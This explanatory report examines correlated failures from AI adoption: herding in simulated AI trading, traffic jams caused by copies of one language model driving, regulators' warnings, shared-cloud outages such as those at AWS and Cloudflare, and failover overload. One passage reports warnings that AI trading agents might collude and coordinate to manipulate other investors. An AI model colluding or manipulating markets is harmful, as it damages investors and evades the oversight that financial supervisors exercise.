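With different thresholds, some selling starts earlier, so small falls become slightly worse. In return, fewer banks sell at once after the larger fall.

The best remedy depends on what makes the agents sell. When every simulated agent sold in response to volatility, varying the settings reduced the worst falls by 65%, while spreading trades over five days reduced them by 19%. When every agent sold in response to losses, spreading trades reduced them by 34%, and the effect of varying the settings was too small to distinguish from chance.

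The timing of the agents' decisions also mattered. Kohli compared the AI agents with older automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on different days for different clients. The worst falls with the AI agents were about one and a half to two times as large as with the older advisers.

Selling can also cause more selling. If every 1% fall in price leads agents to sell enough to cause a further fall of κ%, an initial 1% fall grows to a total of 1 + κ + κ² + … percent, which equals 1/(1 − κ) when κ is below 1. The total is twice the original fall if κ is 0.5, five times if κ is 0.8, and unlimited if κ is 1 or more. The value of κ depends on how much of the market the agents manage, how much they sell after a fall, and how far their sales move the price, not on who supplied their models.

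In the full simulation, however, doubling an order less than doubled its effect on the price, so cascades died out. Even in a much harsher version without this dampening, Kohli estimated κ at only 0.06, which would make a fall about 6% larger. Most of the damage in the simulation therefore came from agents selling at the same time rather than from cascades.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents made the 2020 crash about 8.6 percentage points deeper, but they made the 2008 low slightly shallower because they sold early and bought again before the market reached the bottom. We can't yet check these figures against real trading, since AI agents don't manage money on that scale. The simulation also leaves out investors who might anticipate the agents' sales and either sell first or buy the cheap shares.

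### A traffic jam among copies of one model

Copies of one model do not always act together as they did in the trading examples. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) found the opposite problem in simulated traffic. The study imitated a 2008 experiment in which 22 people drove around a circular track 230 metres long. The drivers were instructed to keep to about 30 km/h and stay a safe distance apart. Waves of stopping and starting formed even though nothing blocked the road.

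In the simulation, 22 copies of GLM-4-Flash, a language model from China, each controlled one car. Every half second, each copy received its car's speed, the distance to the car in front and how fast that distance was changing. It then chose how much to speed up or slow down. A separate program prevented collisions. The copies did not send each other messages, but whenever one braked, the car behind had less room.

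Stop-and-go waves formed here too. The cars averaged 5.4 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2.1. When all the cars followed a standard set of driving rules instead, they averaged 7.8 metres per second and their speeds hardly varied.

The waves began with small differences between the copies' decisions. In one case, a car 5.5 metres behind the car ahead slowed slightly, while another with a gap of only 5.0 metres sped up. In about 18% of the half-second rounds, at least two cars in similar conditions made opposite choices. These choices gradually closed some of the gaps, until one car had to brake hard and the cars behind it had to brake too. Making the model's answers less random hardly helped.

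Traffic stayed smooth when Qi and Guan gave each rule-following car different settings, so differences between drivers were not enough by themselves to cause a jam. When they added strong random jolts to rule-following cars, the standard deviation of the cars' speeds rose only to 0.16.

In runs that mixed the two kinds of car, with 22 cars on the track, traffic jammed in 3 of 10 runs when four cars used the language model, 6 of 11 when five did, and all 10 when six did. With only 10 cars on the track, traffic never jammed, even when the language model drove all of them. The longer gaps between cars gave them more time to recover from a bad decision.

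Each driver on a road reacts to the car in front, so their reactions multiply, whereas agents in a market all react to one price, so their average reaction matters. If each of 22 drivers on a circular road passes on 90% of any change in speed, about 10% of the change is left after one lap. If each passes on 110%, the change becomes about eight times as large. If the two kinds of driver alternate, about 90% is left, so a steady driver can roughly cancel out a jumpy one.

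This arithmetic is too simple to describe the experiment. Qi and Guan calculate that each rule-following car passes on only about 18% of a slow wave in free-flowing traffic, so 17 of them should have smoothed out almost any disturbance. But the language models kept creating new disturbances, and cars that get too close brake much harder than the calculation assumes.

The study doesn't test whether different providers' models would drive better together. It used one small model and one set of instructions, and no run required all the language models to choose the same speed. The smoothest traffic came from identical rule-following cars. Adding another language model would help if it drove steadily, but a varied fleet of unsteady drivers would probably still jam.

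### What financial supervisors expect

Several financial supervisors have warned about herding, in which many AI agents buy or sell together. Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, warned in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to herding and make markets more volatile (quoted in *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets*, Treasury & Risk, 2025).

According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, the Bank argued in a policy paper that firms with similar models and data may take similar positions, but that AI could reduce herding if it gave investors more personal strategies. Kohli's simulation only partly supports the second claim. When agents' views depended more on the individual client, fewer agents crowded into the same shares, but market-wide falls became slightly larger.

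In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published a report on how to monitor AI. The report focuses on firms' reliance on a few outside suppliers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). A-Team Insight reports that in future work the board will pay particular attention to areas where market behaviour may become correlated.

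Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that month that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, took a similar view of advanced AI in a letter to Parliament in April 2026, but she added that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly, because firms planned to use more of it (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). In June, she said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*).

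The warnings became more specific in November 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Barr, by then a Fed governor but no longer in the supervision post, spoke of traders who rely on a few models with overlapping training data. He also warned that agents might move people's deposits faster than banks can respond. In a bank run, each withdrawal leaves the bank with less cash, which gives the remaining agents more reason to withdraw.

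Hall warned the same month that trading agents might collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school on one way this could happen, in which well-informed AI speculators coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The harm in that case depends on the two groups behaving differently, because one exploits the other's predictable reactions.

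Breeden suggested markets might need an equivalent of circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also said the Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on simulations to find out which features of AI agents lead to herding. Such simulations could put several providers' models in one market and vary the models and the selling rules separately.

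## Shared suppliers and overload when a provider fails

Trading agents can all sell at once because they react to the same price. The five banks' models can also all stop at once because they rely on the same equipment and services, even if they come from five providers and make different mistakes.

Two providers may run their models in the same cloud region, a group of data centres that one cloud company operates as a unit. They may also rely on the same network company, type of chip, software libraries and commercial database. A fault in the cloud or the network usually stops the service, which a customer such as a bank notices at once. A fault in a library or a database can be harder to spot, because the models may keep running but give wrong answers.

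Suppose each provider's own faults stop its model 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and the cloud region that all the providers use fails 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours. A bank with one provider then has no working model for about 53 hours a year. If it adds a second, the two providers' own faults coincide for about 13 minutes a year, but the nine hours of cloud failure remain. The second provider is worth having, but a third, fourth and fifth would together save at most another 13 minutes a year. The bank would gain more by adding a provider that uses a different cloud.

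### Three outages that reached many companies

*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) reports that a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled about 8.5 million devices in July 2024. AI didn't cause the outage, but the outage shows how unrelated organisations can fail together because they all installed the same supplier's program.

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud company, on 19 and 20 October 2025 began in a program that AWS ran as three independent copies for safety. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the program updated the list of network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other services use. One copy was running unusually slowly and overwrote a new list with an old one. Another copy, which was deleting old lists at the time, then deleted the list in use. This left the database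 with no addresses, and none of the three copies could repair the list. The extra copies protected AWS if one failed, but their interaction created a new way for all of them to fail.

Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted another twelve. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost contact with many of them. Once the database was back, the system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually fixed it by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system. Later, automatic checks wrongly marked healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service, which left some applications with too little capacity until engineers switched off the automatic removal.

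Using another region gave only partial protection. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data elsewhere could still use them. But for about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, an AWS data service, couldn't log in to any region because the service checked their accounts in the failed one. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but a component there returned wrong account data and locked customers out. AWS had designed the site to bypass that component if it failed to respond, but not if it returned wrong data. Similarly, a bank that switched to a backup model only when its main model stopped responding would not be protected if the main model gave wrong answers.

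ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected. None of them is an AI provider, so the outage is better evidence of how cloud failures spread than of how many AI models a single failure can stop. The database's record of reliability also helps explain why the outage spread so widely. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* observes that engineers often ask why they shouldn't use something so reliable. If each company chooses the most reliable supplier, many may end up with the same one.

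The Cloudflare outage a month later did affect rival AI services. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. The technology site BestHub lists ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity among those that failed. The fault lay between users and these services, so differences between their models offered no protection.

Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a settings file for the machine-learning model it uses to detect bots. A database change filled the file with duplicate entries and pushed it over the software's limit of 200. Attackers change tactics quickly, so Cloudflare sends a new version of the file to its whole network every few minutes, and the bad version soon reached every machine. A company that supplies fraud models has the same reason to send out updates quickly.

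Cloudflare was using two versions of the software that read the file. Both had trouble with it, but having two versions still helped. The new version returned errors. The old one kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also blocked real people. Websites on the old version that didn't use the scores were unaffected. Engineers later reduced the damage by moving two of Cloudflare's own services to the old version.

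The evidence for a larger case in 2026 is weak. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026) describes a simultaneous failure of ChatGPT, Claude, the chatbot Grok and the coding tool Cursor, possibly linked to Microsoft's cloud. The entry is dated September 2026, but its AI-written summary places the outage in June 2024 and gives no confirmed cause.

### An insurer's warning about hidden links

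On 23 November 2026, the University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group published *The AI resilience challenge*, a report on how AI failures could affect many companies at once. University researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September.

The report describes two mechanisms, concentration and correlation. In concentration, many organisations use the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. In correlation, apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision rules. Correlation is harder to notice because no service has to stop. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) explains that it may become visible only when complaints, claims or lawsuits build up at different companies. For example, if all five banks' models wrongly refused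 the same exporters, each bank might see only a few seemingly unconnected complaints.

The researchers also sort risks into four zones, by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread:

- limited losses with understandable causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover
- losses with identifiable causes that can hit many companies at once
- errors that are hard to understand, or for which liability is unclear
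- systemic losses whose causes and scale are very hard to determine in advance

An outage like Cloudflare's seems to fit the second zone. A blind spot shared by several providers' models might start in the third zone and move to the fourth as more banks adopt those models.

These are expert judgements, and most of the experts worked for the insurer. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. Netzwoche adds that the study gives no probabilities of failure for its zones. The study is therefore useful as a checklist, but it can't show that shared weaknesses are common. The experiments on overlapping errors are much better evidence for that.

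Zurich has a commercial interest in the subject. A warning about AI risk could help an insurer justify higher prices or narrower cover, and the report suggests that governments may need to share the largest losses, as some already do for terrorism and natural disasters. Zurich also works with the university in an AI lab, announced in Zurich Insurance's *Zurich is reimagining the future of insurance with ambitious new AI Lab* (2025).

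But an insurer also has good reason to get this right. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will very rarely see more than 20 in a year. If they all depend on one shared supplier, it will see 1,000 claims in about one year in a hundred, so it needs far more money in reserve.

The report treats insurability as a test of whether AI risks remain manageable. Possible warning signs include rising premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions. Cueto cites an August Reuters article saying that insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, rather than adding exclusions.

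Zurich advises companies to trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, make someone clearly accountable for each AI system, and limit what the systems may do. It also advises them to test whether they can override AI decisions, keep critical work going during a disruption, and switch to an alternative. For the banks, tracing dependencies would mean first asking each provider which clouds, network companies and data sources it uses. Switching is harder to test, because a bank that tries its backup on a normal day won't learn what happens when every other bank switches too.

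### When everyone switches at once

A failed provider's customers can overload its rivals, even if the rivals share no supplier with it. Suppose n equal providers each use a fraction u of their capacity. One fails, and the others divide its work equally. Each of them then uses

u + u/(n − 1) = u·n/(n − 1)

of its capacity. This is at most 1 only if

u ≤ 1 − 1/n.

With four providers the limit is 75%, and with ten it is 90%. If the providers differ in size but are equally busy, the limit is 1 − s, where s is the failed provider's share of total capacity. The last two rows of the table describe a market where one provider has 60% of the capacity and four others have 10% each.

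| Market | Use before the failure | Use at the remaining providers |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal providers | 70% | 93% |
| Four equal providers | 80% | 107% |
| Ten equal providers | 70% | 78% |
| Ten equal providers | 80% | 89% |
| One dominant provider, which fails | 70% | 175% |
| One dominant provider, but a small one fails | 70% | 78% |

Having more providers helps even if their models behave identically, because each failure shifts less work to the others. It also reduces the spare capacity needed. Ten equal providers can survive one failure by keeping 10% of their capacity idle, while four need to keep 25% idle. In the market with a dominant provider, the others could replace it only if the industry normally used no more than 40% of its capacity.

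The formula assumes that providers fail separately. If four providers run on two clouds, two on each, one cloud failure removes half the capacity. The limit is then 50%. If all four were running at 70%, the failure would push the remaining two to 140%.

It also assumes that customers spread out. If ten providers run at 80% and all the failed provider's customers have chosen the same backup, that backup faces demand equal to 160% of its capacity while the other eight have spare capacity. Banks could reduce this risk by choosing different backups, but no bank can arrange that alone. But some customers will wait rather than switch. With four providers at 80%, the other three can handle the load if no more than three-quarters of the failed provider's work moves to them.

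An overload becomes a cascade only if it makes another provider fail. Suppose each of the four providers running at 80% of capacity can handle 100 requests a minute, so together they receive 320. After one fails, the other three can handle 300. If they refuse the excess, about 6% of requests go unanswered. If the overload crashes one of them instead, the last two face 160 requests each and probably crash as well. Customers could therefore lose 6% of the service or all of it, depending on how providers handle excess requests.

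Retries make the shortage worse. If customers' software resends all 20 refused requests a minute later, they arrive with 320 new ones, and the providers have to refuse 40. After an hour at this rate, 1,200 requests are waiting. After Cloudflare replaced the bad file, a backlog of login attempts, together with retries, overloaded its customer dashboard for most of an hour. After its own outage, AWS decided to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue and cap how much capacity its automatic checks can remove.

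Switching also affects the banks' decisions, because if two banks move to the model that a third already uses, all three have the same blind spots until the outage ends. Switching in haste creates other risks. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for organisations that had worked around it, such as whether staff had moved work to personal devices or opened new supplier accounts "just for now". A bank that can't switch safely could hold large payments for human review and clear small ones by a simple rule.

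### The chatbot outages of June 2024

On the morning of 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all had outages. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that Claude and Perplexity recovered sooner than ChatGPT, and that Google's Gemini seemed to work normally apart from brief connection problems.

ChatGPT had already been down for more than four hours overnight, and it failed again from 7:14 to 10:07 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI later explained that the software that manages connections to one of its databases had sent surges of traffic that made the database unavailable. This doesn't explain why two rivals also had trouble that morning.

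One theory is that ChatGPT's users overwhelmed the alternatives. DailyAI reported that searches for alternatives to ChatGPT rose by 60%. According to *AI apocalypse*, Best of AI's summary of a TechCrunch story, Perplexity's site briefly showed an over-capacity message. Both fit the theory, but a rise in searches doesn't show how many people switched. Claude and Perplexity also recovered while ChatGPT was still down, which counts against the theory, although the two companies might have added capacity or turned some users away. Neither had explained its outage when the TechCrunch story appeared, and the cause has never been established.

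A similar coincidence had occurred on 8 November 2023. *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI* describes an OpenAI outage that the company linked to a flood of apparently malicious traffic. Claude also had problems that day, for unknown reasons. Some overlaps are likely by chance. If two services each have trouble on one day in 20, independently, they will have trouble on the same day about once a year.

Anthropic's and Perplexity's traffic records could show whether ChatGPT's users caused the trouble in June 2024. If they did, requests to each service should have risen sharply after 7:14 a.m. and before its first errors.
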